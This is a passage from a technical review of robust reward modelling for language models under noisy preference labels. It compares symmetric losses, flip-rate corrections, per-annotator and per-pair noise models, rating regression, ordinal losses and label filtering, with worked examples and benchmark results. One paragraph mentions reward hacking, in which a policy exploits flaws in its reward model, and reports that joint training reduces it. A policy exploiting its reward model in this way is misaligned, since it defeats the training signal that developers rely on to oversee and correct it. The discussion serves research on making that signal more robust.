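Let $z$ be the margin in the direction of the label, so that $z = m$ when the label favours A and $z = -m$ when it favours B. A loss $\ell$ is *symmetric* if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$ for every $z$. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+\exp(z))$, is symmetric with $K = 1$. It equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so it is the same as absolute error, the improper loss from the first section.

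Let $R$ be a reward model's average loss on correct labels, also called its *risk*. When a label flips, the loss on that pair changes from $\ell(z)$ to $\ell(-z)$, which is $K - \ell(z)$. If a fraction $e$ of labels flip at random, the average loss on the recorded labels is

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (1-e)\,R + e\,(K-R) = (1-2e)\,R + eK.$$

For the sigmoid loss and a flip rate of 0.2, the risk on noisy labels is $0.6R + 0.2$, where $R$ is the risk on correct labels. So of two reward models, the one with the lower risk on correct labels also has the lower risk on noisy ones. This holds for any flip rate below one half, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. Nishimori and colleagues use the equivalence described in the previous section to extend the result to one-sided flips. The logistic loss doesn't guarantee this ordering because its sum $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ grows from 1.39 at a margin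 of 0 to 5.01 at a margin of 5, so flips penalise large margins more than small ones.

If the flip rate varies between pairs, the same substitution gives each pair its own factor of $1-2e$. A clear pair with a 5% flip rate gets a weight of 0.9, and a close pair with a 40% flip rate gets 0.2. A network that can order every pair correctly still minimizes the risk by doing so, but a network that can't will tend to make its mistakes on the pairs with high flip rates.

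The sigmoid loss is robust in this way, but it preserves only the order of the responses, not the strength of the preference. On the example pair, the expected loss is $0.9 - 0.8\,\sigma(m)$ with correct labels and $0.74 - 0.48\,\sigma(m)$ with recorded ones. Both are lowest when $\sigma(m)$ is 1, as they would be if careful annotators preferred A with probability 0.51. According to Nishimori and colleagues, no symmetric loss can recover the preference probability. They also study the *ramp* loss, which is flat for margins below −1 and above 1, and the *unhinged* loss, $1-z$, which is linear and has no lower bound.

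For a record with label 1, the losses have different gradients when the model predicts the opposite label. The corrections here assume a flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | Fitted probability, example pair | Gradient at margin −5 | At margin 0 | At margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 0.74 | −0.993 | −0.50 | −0.007 |
| Label smoothing | 0.64 | −0.793 | −0.30 | +0.193 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.90 | −1.327 | −0.83 | −0.340 |
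| Channel correction | 0.90 | −0.020 | −0.30 | −0.005 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | −0.007 | −0.25 | −0.007 |

At a margin of −5, the channel and sigmoid losses have gradients close to zero, so the label has almost no effect on training. This helps only if the label is wrong. The unbiased correction instead has a larger gradient than the uncorrected loss.

At a margin of 0, the five gradients differ only in size, and their ratios are the same when the label is 0. DPO starts with a margin of exactly 0 on every pair because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The earliest updates under these losses therefore differ only in step length. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, remove most of that difference, so a correction can do little until the margins have grown.

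### What a correct order guarantees

Discarding the strength of preferences would matter less if the order of the responses were enough to train a good policy. Nishimori and colleagues call a learned reward *rank-preserving* if it puts every pair of responses in the same order as the true reward. They prove that the policy that maximizes such a reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem requires that the responses are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each one a nonzero probability.

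The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the learned score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor rises with the score, so if the scores order the responses correctly, the policy shifts probability from worse responses to better ones.

The size of the improvement depends on the learned scores as well as their order. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, for an average of 3.67. A learned reward of 0, 5 and 5.01 ranks them correctly but scores the second and third almost equally. With $\beta = 1$, optimising this learned reward raises the average true reward to 5.50, while optimising the true reward would raise it to almost 10. The theorem covers both policies because it guarantees only an improvement over the reference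 policy, not the best available policy.

It also assumes that every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, but a typical dataset holds only two responses per prompt, and the reward model has to extrapolate to all the others. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data. Im and Li (2026) study limited data in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* For a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, they describe how generalisation worsens as the noise rate rises and how this depends on the number of samples.

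The theorem alone is not a reason to prefer symmetric losses, because Nishimori and colleagues prove rank preservation for any *classification-calibrated* loss, roughly one whose minimiser always predicts the more likely label. The logistic loss qualifies, and on the example pair it keeps A ahead with 0.74. The practical advantage of symmetric losses comes from the equation for $R_{\text{noisy}}$, which also holds for reward models that get some pairs wrong. When a network cannot order every pair correctly, uniform flips do not change which compromise minimises a symmetric loss, but they may change which one minimises the logistic loss.

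### Tests on digits and language models

The handwritten-digit experiment from the previous section, which trained separate reward models, also compared the logistic loss with four others. Nishimori and colleagues drew the original labels from the Bradley-Terry model, using each digit's value as its reward, and then flipped some of them. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
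|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge (not symmetric) | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

At a flip rate of 20%, the ramp and sigmoid losses beat the logistic loss by about 12 points of accuracy. They are also slightly more accurate without added flips, perhaps because Bradley-Terry labels are already random, since 27% of the labels for neighbouring digits favour the smaller digit. Symmetric losses preserve the order of the items but discard the preference probabilities, and accuracy measures only the order. The test did not include label smoothing or either of the corrections that use a flip rate.

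The language-model test included label smoothing (cDPO) and the unbiased correction (rDPO), but it trained policies rather than reward models. Nishimori and colleagues used 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers with reference answers. At a flip rate of 40%, the win rates on Anthropic HH were 79.6% for DPO, 79.7% for both cDPO and rDPO, and 82.1% for the sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback, they were 55.5% for DPO, 54.4% for cDPO, 55.2% for rDPO and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss.

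rDPO did no better than DPO even though the experimenters gave it the exact flip rate. A single pass that starts from zero margins may not let the margins grow enough for the correction to matter. The sigmoid loss was also ahead of DPO without added flips, by 1.3 points on Anthropic HH and 3.0 on UltraFeedback, so robustness to the added flips accounts for only part of its lead.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint, which reported consistent improvements over DPO, cDPO and rDPO. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

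### Deciding which labels to doubt

Using a single flip rate assumes that careful and careless judgements are equally likely to be wrong. Several methods instead estimate how reliable each label is, and most of them use what a model has learned from the rest of the data.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an early version for reward models in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and called the average margin in favour of the recorded choice the *preference strength*. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, it was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one pair with a preference strength of −5.86, the recorded choice answered a question about how to study with "That's a tough one", while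 the rejected response gave practical advice.

To test the measure, they sorted validation pairs by preference strength into groups of 500 and compared the original labels with GPT-4's. Agreement was 95.6% in the group with the highest strengths, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. They then trained a new reward model with the sigmoid of the preference strength as a soft label. For the question about studying, the target for the recorded choice is 0.003, which almost completely reverses the original label. The pair's own label affects this target only through the ten models. Once those models are trained, swapping the recorded choice also reverses the sign of the strength, so the new model's loss does not change. Any bias that all ten models share therefore passes into the targets.

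With ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, even on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. With the soft labels, accuracy stayed stable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained policies with the reward models and used GPT-4-turbo to compare the policies on 100 prompts per category. The soft-label version won 69 comparisons against ordinary RLHF and lost 7 on harmlessness. On helpfulness it won 24 and lost 16, a gap that chance could easily produce. Reversing the labels with the lowest strength did nearly as well on harmlessness, with 66 wins and 10 losses.

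In 2025, Cao and colleagues published a method, renamed *RE-PO* for its 2026 conference version, that keeps each recorded label and uses the estimated probability that it is correct as a soft label. In log-odds, the soft label is the model's margin plus a term for the annotator's reliability, which is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for an annotator who is right 80% of the time. Subtracting the soft label from $\sigma(m)$ gives exactly the gradient of the channel correction, so RE-PO is a channel correction that learns a separate flip rate for each annotator.

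Cao and colleagues' algorithm recomputes the soft labels for every batch, and the bonus is positive for any annotator whose reliability is above 50%. The soft label for such an annotator therefore always lies between the model's prediction and the recorded label. Even a label to which the model gives a very low probability still pushes training towards the annotator's choice, though very weakly. This contradicts the paper's statement that such a label pushes training in the opposite direction.

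This weakness affects correct labels too. Suppose that most annotators skim and prefer a fluent summary to an accurate one, and that the model has learned to give the accurate summary a probability of only 0.05. A careful annotator with an estimated reliability of 0.8 chooses the accurate summary. The probability that RE-PO assigns to this label being correct is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8 + 0.95\times 0.2} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17.$$

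The gradient is 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12, about an eighth of the −0.95 that the uncorrected loss would apply. The annotator's estimated reliability then falls. If 30% of this person's labels are catches of this kind and the rest get a weight of 0.97, the new estimate is 0.73, and the next such label gets a weight of only 0.13. The best annotator in the dataset ends up with one of the lower reliability estimates. The convergence proof does not cover this case, because the model's probabilities are wrong from the start.

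The published evidence for *RE-PO* concerns policies. Adding it to four existing training methods raised the win rates of Mistral and Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, by up to 7.0%. The 2025 version of the paper said that RE-PO "consistently" improves the four methods, but the conference version says "generally".

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, goes further and removes suspicious labels. It alternates between training a policy and dropping a fixed share of the pairs with the highest loss. For any fixed model, the best weight for each pair in their formulation is 0 or 1, so each pair is either kept or dropped. The ordinary DPO loss is poor at separating wrong labels from right ones. Liang and colleagues calculate that, with a flip rate of 30% and true preference probabilities of 0.6, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their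 final values before a wrong label is sure to have a higher loss than a right one.

Liang and colleagues train ROPO with a loss whose gradient mixes those of the logistic and sigmoid losses in proportions set by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$, a label to which the model assigns zero probability has a weight of 0.33, compared with 1 under the logistic loss and 0 under the sigmoid loss. They report that policies trained with ROPO lost at most 4% in win rate when 40% of the labels were artificially flipped. Nishimori and colleagues tested the loss without ROPO's filtering at the same flip rate. It scored 81.2% on Anthropic HH and 58.4% on UltraFeedback, close to the sigmoid loss.

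Filtering removes real disagreement along with errors. Of 100 labels on the example pair, 26 favour B. On average, 18 of these are flips and 8 come from annotators who prefer B. Once the model favours A, all 26 have a higher loss than the other 74. If a filter drops them, only labels for A remain, and the best margin under the logistic loss is infinite. The careful annotator's label from the previous example, with a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.0, would be among the first removed. ROPO partly makes up for discarded prompts by sampling new responses, but this doesn't restore the lost labels.

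The chance that a label is flipped may also depend on observable features of the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces FA-DPO, which gives each pair its own flip rate inside the channel correction and learns the rates during training. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and the scores implied by the policy. None of these features depends on which response the annotator chose. The regression is trained first, in a warm-up phase, and then training alternates between it and the policy.

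The warm-up matters because the data alone cannot determine whether the model or the labels are wrong. Replacing every preference $p$ by $1-p$ and every flip rate $e$ by $1-e$ leaves the probability of each recorded label unchanged. A model with all its preferences backwards can therefore fit the data just as well if the flip model treats nearly every label as wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped in HH Golden, a variant of Anthropic's dataset, accuracy was 77% to 85% without a warm-up and 96.8% to 98.6% with one.

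The main experiments trained policies and used their implied rewards to measure accuracy on clean test pairs. With 40% of the training labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 70.8% with FA-DPO, 51.9% with DPO, and 47.7% with rDPO, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair. On HH Golden, accuracy was 98.8% with FA-DPO and 58.6% with DPO. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78.9% on UltraFeedback with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

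However, the simulation favoured the method. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, and reversed every pair whose simulated flip probability exceeded 0.8. To make the task harder, they gave the learner only the length features, but length was the only feature it needed, since a pair's average length had a correlation of 0.95 with its flip probability.

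FA-DPO's advantage was much smaller without added flips, when the only noise was whatever the datasets already contained. On UltraFeedback, the one-billion-parameter model reached 73.1% accuracy with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but its win rates were nearly the same, at 66.9% and 67.0%. On HH Golden, FA-DPO beat DPO by 0.7 points in accuracy and 1.7 in win rate.

FA-DPO can also handle a rare correct label worse than RE-PO does with reliable annotators, because its learned flip rate can exceed one half. Suppose annotators usually get long pairs wrong and the flip model learns a rate of 0.9 for them. If a careful annotator labels a long pair correctly, the gradient changes sign and pushes the policy towards the worse response. Xu and colleagues present this reversal as self-correction, which is accurate only for the nine in ten labels that are wrong.

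## Choosing between rating regression and pairwise classification

The corrections above deal with annotators who choose the wrong one of two responses. In rating regression, the developer instead asks annotators to rate each response and fits the score $r$ to the rating $y$ by minimising $(r-y)^2$. A rating can be a point too high, too close to the middle of the scale, or unrelated to the response, but it can't be reversed as a choice between two responses can.

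### An annotator who is one point too generous

Suppose most annotators would give summary A a 7 out of 10 and summary B a 6, but one annotator rates everything a point higher. If she rates both summaries, she records 8 and 7. For a model that scores them 7 and 6, the gradient $2(r-y)$ is −2 for each response, so both scores rise by the same amount and the margin stays at 1. If she is asked to choose between the summaries instead, she picks A, as the others would. Her choice therefore gives the same pairwise gradient as theirs, which is σ(1) − 1 = −0.27 at a margin of 1.

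A rater who scores every summary one point higher than other raters do can distort the margin between two summaries when different people rate them. If the others would give summary A a 7 and summary B a 6, and she rates only B, both summaries get a 7 and squared error fits a margin of 0 instead of 1. If she provides half of all ratings, assigned at random, the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, so the margin is right in the long run. With one rating per summary, however, the difference is correct only half the time. The summaries tie a quarter of the time and are two points apart the other quarter. More ratings average this out, unless she rates all the responses from one language model, in which case the reward model learns to give that model's style an extra point.

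Subtracting each annotator's average rating corrects for a tendency to rate high or low if everyone rated a similar mix of responses. If one annotator rated only the stronger model's responses, the subtraction also removes the real difference in quality. Subtraction can't recover preferences lost at the end of the scale either. If response A deserves a 10 and response B a 9, a generous annotator gives both a 10, even though she would have picked A in a direct comparison.

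A pairwise label records which response is better, but not how much better or how good either one is. An annotator would choose summary A over summary B whether they deserved 7 and 6, 10 and 1, or 2 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap shows only in how often annotators disagree, which can't be measured with one label per pair. Ratings record both the gap and the quality of each response, so a developer can discard every response rated below 5, compare answers to different prompts, or reuse old scores as targets in a later round.

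Careless ratings also distort scores differently from flipped choices. Suppose annotators pick 20% of their ratings at random on a scale from 0 to 4, whose midpoint is 2. A response that deserves a 4 averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and one that deserves a 1 averages 1.2. Every difference shrinks by the same 20%, so multiplying the fitted scores by 1.25 restores the differences. Uniform flips shrink differences unevenly, so no single multiplier can restore them.

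### A 13-point gap with unequal training

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison here, in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They turned each of 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into two reward models. They trained one with squared error on the ratings in HelpSteer2 and the other with the pairwise logistic loss on HelpSteer2-Preference, which records choices between the same responses. They tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs whose overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

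Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 models. Its average was 75.6%, against 62.6% for the pairwise loss.

| Base model | Regression | Pairwise loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1% | 72.3% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5% | 76.1% | 10.4 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 85.9% | 57.7% | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2% | 68.7% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 59.0% | 61.6% | −2.6 |

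Ahrabian and colleagues write that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as the Gemma and Qwen models at the top of this table. They suggest that it might close at 70 billion parameters, where *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 2024 paper that introduced the pairwise dataset, had found the two methods about equal. Their results hardly support this trend. The gap for gemma-2-9b-it is above the average of 13 points, and the largest model, Falcon3-10B, has the largest gap. The average gap among strong models also depends on how one picks them. It is 8.6 points for the five with the best pairwise scores and 20.0 for the five with the best regression scores. Choosing models by their score on one method favours that method, so neither average is much evidence about a model of 70 billion parameters.

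The two methods differed in the information they received and in how they were trained. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of each response on several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, while a pairwise label is a single choice. To combine the predicted attributes into one score, Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, so the regression models also used some pairwise labels. Because the weights could be negative, verbosity could lower a response's score.

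The pairwise data also leave out pairs of responses that annotators could not tell apart, while HelpSteer2 keeps the ratings of such responses. Ahrabian and colleagues explain that binary Bradley-Terry training cannot model these ties. This is true of hard labels, but a soft label of 0.5 gives the gradient σ(m) − 0.5, which pulls the margin m towards zero. Dropping the ties removed the only pairwise labels that directly marked two responses as close.

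Finally, the regression models were trained for two epochs and the pairwise models for one. Each pair contains two responses, so at the same batch size of 64, the regression models received about four times as many updates. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count 8,677 training pairs in HelpSteer2, or about 136 updates per epoch. They trained for eight epochs and got much better results from pairwise losses. With a loss that requires larger margins for stronger preferences, their Llama-3.1-8B model scored 80.2% on RewardBench and their Mistral-7B model 74.9%. In the earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% with the plain pairwise loss, and three versions of Mistral-7B scored between 54.5% and 57.8%. Labels for preference strength may explain part of this difference, but short training probably explains some of it too. However, Ahrabian and colleagues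 report more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss.

The 13-point advantage therefore reflects a comparison between training on several ratings per response, with more updates, and training on one choice per pair. This is a good reason to collect attribute ratings when annotators can provide them, but only weak evidence for choosing squared error over the pairwise loss.

### The same test results as ratings and as pairs

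Code allows a closer match because a developer can produce both kinds of label from the same test results. *MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models write and repair programs together. A program may pass the few public tests and still fail the hidden ones, so a reward model picks the final answer from the programs that passed the public tests.

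The reward model's training data consists of eight solutions to every problem from each language model. A solution was labelled 1 if it passed all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. One version of the reward model minimises the squared error between this label and the sigmoid of its score. The other uses the pairwise logistic loss, mostly on pairs of a passing and a failing solution to the same problem. Both versions start from the same reward model with eight billion parameters, and the finished system uses squared error. Because the labels come from running the code, this comparison isolates the effect of label format and provides little evidence about annotator noise.

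The two formats still don't carry the same information. If four of a problem's eight solutions pass, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a passing and a failing solution. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there are no pairs, and the problem contributes nothing to the pairwise loss. Squared error uses every solution, though part of what the model learns from it may be useless for picking the best one. Suppose seven of eight solutions to an easy problem pass and one of eight to a hard problem does. A model that predicts 0.875 for every solution to the easy problem and 0.125 for every solution to the hard one has an average squared error of 0.109, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 everywhere. It has learned which problem is easier, but not which solutions to either problem are better. Learning this difference in difficulty doesn't reduce the pairwise loss, because a problem's difficulty cancels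 in the margin between the scores of two of its solutions.

The choice of metric can hide the same failure. Wang, Li and colleagues evaluate the reward models on solutions to 175 held-out problems, partly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random passing solution scores above a random failing one. In the example, the model that scores solutions only by problem difficulty gets an AUC of 0.875 when both problems are pooled, but 0.5, which is chance, within each problem. The system chooses between solutions to one problem, so accuracy within problems is the fairer way to compare squared error with the pairwise loss.

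### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Annotators can also say how much better one response is than the other. Because they still compare the two directly, an annotator's tendency to rate generously cancels out, and the label also gives some information about the size of the difference in quality. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (A is much better).

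The usual ways to include levels of preference strength modify the pairwise loss by hand. Llama 2 subtracted a fixed amount from the margin, up to 3 for the strongest preference, before applying the sigmoid. HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, which has the same effect as repeating the record that many times. With both methods, the loss for a single pair is still lowest at an infinite margin. Multiplying the loss also triples the effect of a wrong label of 3. A third method replaces the levels with soft labels that the developer has to guess, such as 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which correspond to margins of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94.

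Afsharrad and colleagues learn them instead. Their *ordinal* model divides the range of possible margins into intervals, one per level, with thresholds that the network learns along with the scores. If level $k$ lies between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability at margin $m$ is

$$P(z=k) = \sigma(b-m) - \sigma(a-m),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The lowest level has $a=-\infty$ and the highest has $b=+\infty$. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A. Differentiating the loss gives

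$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m-b) - \sigma(a-m),$$

which is zero at the midpoint of the interval. Take thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on the positive side and their mirror images on the negative side, and suppose the current margin is 2.

| Label | Interval | Probability at margin 2 | Gradient at margin 2 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.11 | +0.74 | 0 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.20 | +0.44 | 1 |
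| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 2.25 |
| A much better | above 3 | 0.27 | −0.73 | infinite |

The three levels that favour B share the remaining 8% of the probability. The pairwise logistic loss would have a gradient of −0.12 for each of the three labels that favour A, so all three would push the margin up. Under the ordinal loss, a "slightly better" label lowers an overconfident margin, and ties are also useful for training.

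However, a reversed label produces about as large a gradient under this loss as under the pairwise loss. If the model has a margin of 5 in A's favour and the annotator says that B is much better, the gradient is σ(8), or almost 1. The developer also has to limit the size of the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training margin lies in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds, which kept the scores bounded in their experiments.

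Averaged over six combinations of two datasets and three base models, the symmetric ordinal loss scored 78.5% on RewardBench. The three hand-made methods scored 76.8% (multiplying the loss), 75.4% (subtracting from the margin) and 73.8% (soft labels). On three of the six combinations, at least one of them beat the ordinal loss, by up to 3.9 points, so the ordinal loss looks like a good default but not a sure improvement.

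The learned thresholds also predict the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the hand-made models after training, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. They report that when the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain pairwise loss. The penalty on thresholds also shrinks the correct margins, so this comparison exaggerates the improvement for reinforcement learning if the developer rescales the rewards.

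### Shifted labels and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted HelpSteer2's labels in two ways and retrained the symmetric model on Llama-3.1-8B. For *shift noise*, they moved a label up or down one level with equal probability, keeping it within the scale. For *random noise*, they replaced the label with one of the seven levels, each equally likely. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs.

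| Labels corrupted | Shift: RewardBench | Shift: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one level had almost no effect, which the paper attributes to learned thresholds that absorb systematic bias. But a shift that small cannot reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", and a tie becomes a slight preference for one side. Both benchmarks measure only whether the better response scores higher, so even a model without learned thresholds might have done well.

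The shifts also go up as often as down, so they aren't systematic in the usual sense. An annotator who consistently exaggerates would move every label away from zero, which smaller thresholds could account for. An annotator who favours the first response would move every label in the same direction, turning ties into slight preferences for A and slight preferences for B into ties. Symmetric thresholds can't represent this bias, although the equal-sided version of the loss would average it out if the developer randomised the order of the responses. The experiment tested neither kind of annotator.

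Random replacement reverses some preferences. Of the seven levels, three favour the other response and one is a tie, so corrupting 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences and turns another 4% into ties. At 50% corruption about 21% are reversed, and at 75% about 32%. At 25%, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although the paper describes performance at this level as matching the baseline. The size of the effect at 25% is uncertain because the drop is only slightly larger than the 3.5 points lost at 75% shift noise, which may be variation between runs. The decline at 50% and 75% is clear on both benchmarks.

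These experiments show that a model trained with the ordinal loss can learn from badly corrupted labels. They don't show that the ordinal loss handles such labels better than the pairwise loss, because Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a Bradley-Terry model on the corrupted data.

### One network with two heads

A developer who has both ratings and pairs doesn't need to choose. One network can read the prompt and the response, and two small output layers, or *heads*, can turn its internal representation into a pairwise score and a set of predicted attribute ratings $\hat r_k$. The combined loss is

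$$-\log\sigma(m) + \lambda\sum_k(\hat r_k-y_k)^2,$$

where $m$ is the margin from the pairwise head, $y_k$ is the rating on attribute $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ratings. Each term needs only its own records, so the ratings and the pairs can come from different datasets.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains reward models in this way and proves the link between rating error and preference error mentioned in the first section. To see why such a link exists, suppose ratings are on the Bradley-Terry scale and each predicted rating is within 0.4 of its true value. The difference between two ratings is then off by at most 0.8. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so the preference probability is off by at most 0.2. The reverse doesn't hold, because adding the same constant to every rating leaves the preferences unchanged.

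The practical argument for joint training is that the rating and pairwise heads share layers, so the pairwise head can use what those layers learn from ratings. A network trained only on pairs can reward length if the longer response usually wins. If the same layers also have to predict correctness and verbosity separately, they must represent the difference between them. The paper reports that existing defences against *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward model, work poorly when the test data come from a different distribution than the reward model's training data. Adding the rating loss made the pairwise head more robust there. Training on pairs also improved the rating head, and a model with seven billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

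Joint training on ratings and pairwise choices gives the network more labels as well as a different loss. A fair test of the loss would compare the joint model with a single-head model that receives the same information, for example with the ratings converted into extra pairs. Joint training also can't correct errors that the ratings and choices share. If the same annotators favor fluent but incorrect answers in both, both heads will learn that preference.

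### Leaving out ratings that similar responses contradict

When a dataset contains only labels on single responses, a developer can check each label against the labels of similar responses. Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates appeared earlier, do this with *optimal transport*, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the model's predictions and leaves out the labels that match too poorly.

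A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector $z$, so that similar texts lie close together. For every label $y_i$ and prediction $r_j$ in a batch, the cost of a match is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(y_i,r_j),$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary loss such as squared error. A solver then finds the cheapest set of matches that covers a fraction $\kappa$ of the batch, and the reward model minimises $\ell$ on those matches only. The process repeats for the next batch.

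Suppose a batch contains five nearly identical refusals of a dangerous request. Four are correctly labeled 1 for safe, and one is mislabeled 0. The model predicts about 0.9 for all five. Matching any of these predictions to a correct label gives a squared error of about 0.01, while matching one to the wrong label gives 0.81. A prediction near 0 would fit the wrong label, but it would belong to a very different response, so the distance between the texts makes the penalty for that match large too. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the solver keeps the four correct labels and drops the wrong one.

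SelectiveRM assumes that responses with similar vectors deserve similar scores. This is reasonable for the refusals but risky for two fluent summaries that differ only in a date. In that case SelectiveRM, like ROPO's filter, can discard a careful annotator's correct label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that mimics the patterns of clean data could make the method fail. They also find that the best $\kappa$ is about one minus the noise rate, so the developer still needs an estimate of that rate.

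After some labels are dropped, the loss against the correct labels has a proven upper limit, which is tighter when the dropped labels are mostly wrong. The proof requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going through an intermediate value never makes the total smaller. Squared error violates this, because the loss from 0 to 1 is 1, but the losses from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 are 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover rating regression with squared error, which is the most common form, although dropping labels may still work there.

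In their experiments, Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to 0 or 1, depending on whether they were above the mean, and flipped some of the training labels. A small network then predicted these labels from the vectors of an existing reward model. The figures below are squared errors on unflipped test labels, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SelectiveRM |
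|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Other methods that handle noisy labels achieve most of the improvement over ordinary training, and the margin over the best of them is small on all three datasets. Dropping labels matters more than comparing texts. On HelpSteer, a version that ignored the distance between vectors but dropped high-cost labels reached 0.065, while a version that used the distance and kept every label reached 0.067.

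The experiments used only 0 or 1 labels and introduced errors by flipping them artificially, so they don't cover annotators who rate generously or ratings that are off by a point. The vectors came from a model that had already learned human preferences, which probably made wrong labels easier to spot.

Pan and colleagues then trained policies with the resulting reward models and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge their safety. On three sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, SelectiveRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 (HarmBench), from 0.217 to 0.268 (FFT) and from 0.658 to 0.684 (DAN). ILDE, the strongest competitor they tested this way, reached 0.740, 0.255 and 0.671.

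## Choosing the form of the model's output

The last layer of a reward model trained on ratings or choices can return any real number, a probability between 0 and 1, or a set of probabilities for bins along a scale. The form of the output limits which scores the model can give and changes how much a wrong label shifts them.

### An unbounded score has no zero and no ceiling

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the margins between scores, so all the scores can shift together without changing the loss. Responses share the network's weights, so an update that raises one score often raises others too. This *score drift* is harmless when a developer compares two answers to one prompt, but it causes problems when the developer discards every response below a fixed threshold, compares scores from two checkpoints, or adds the score to another reward.

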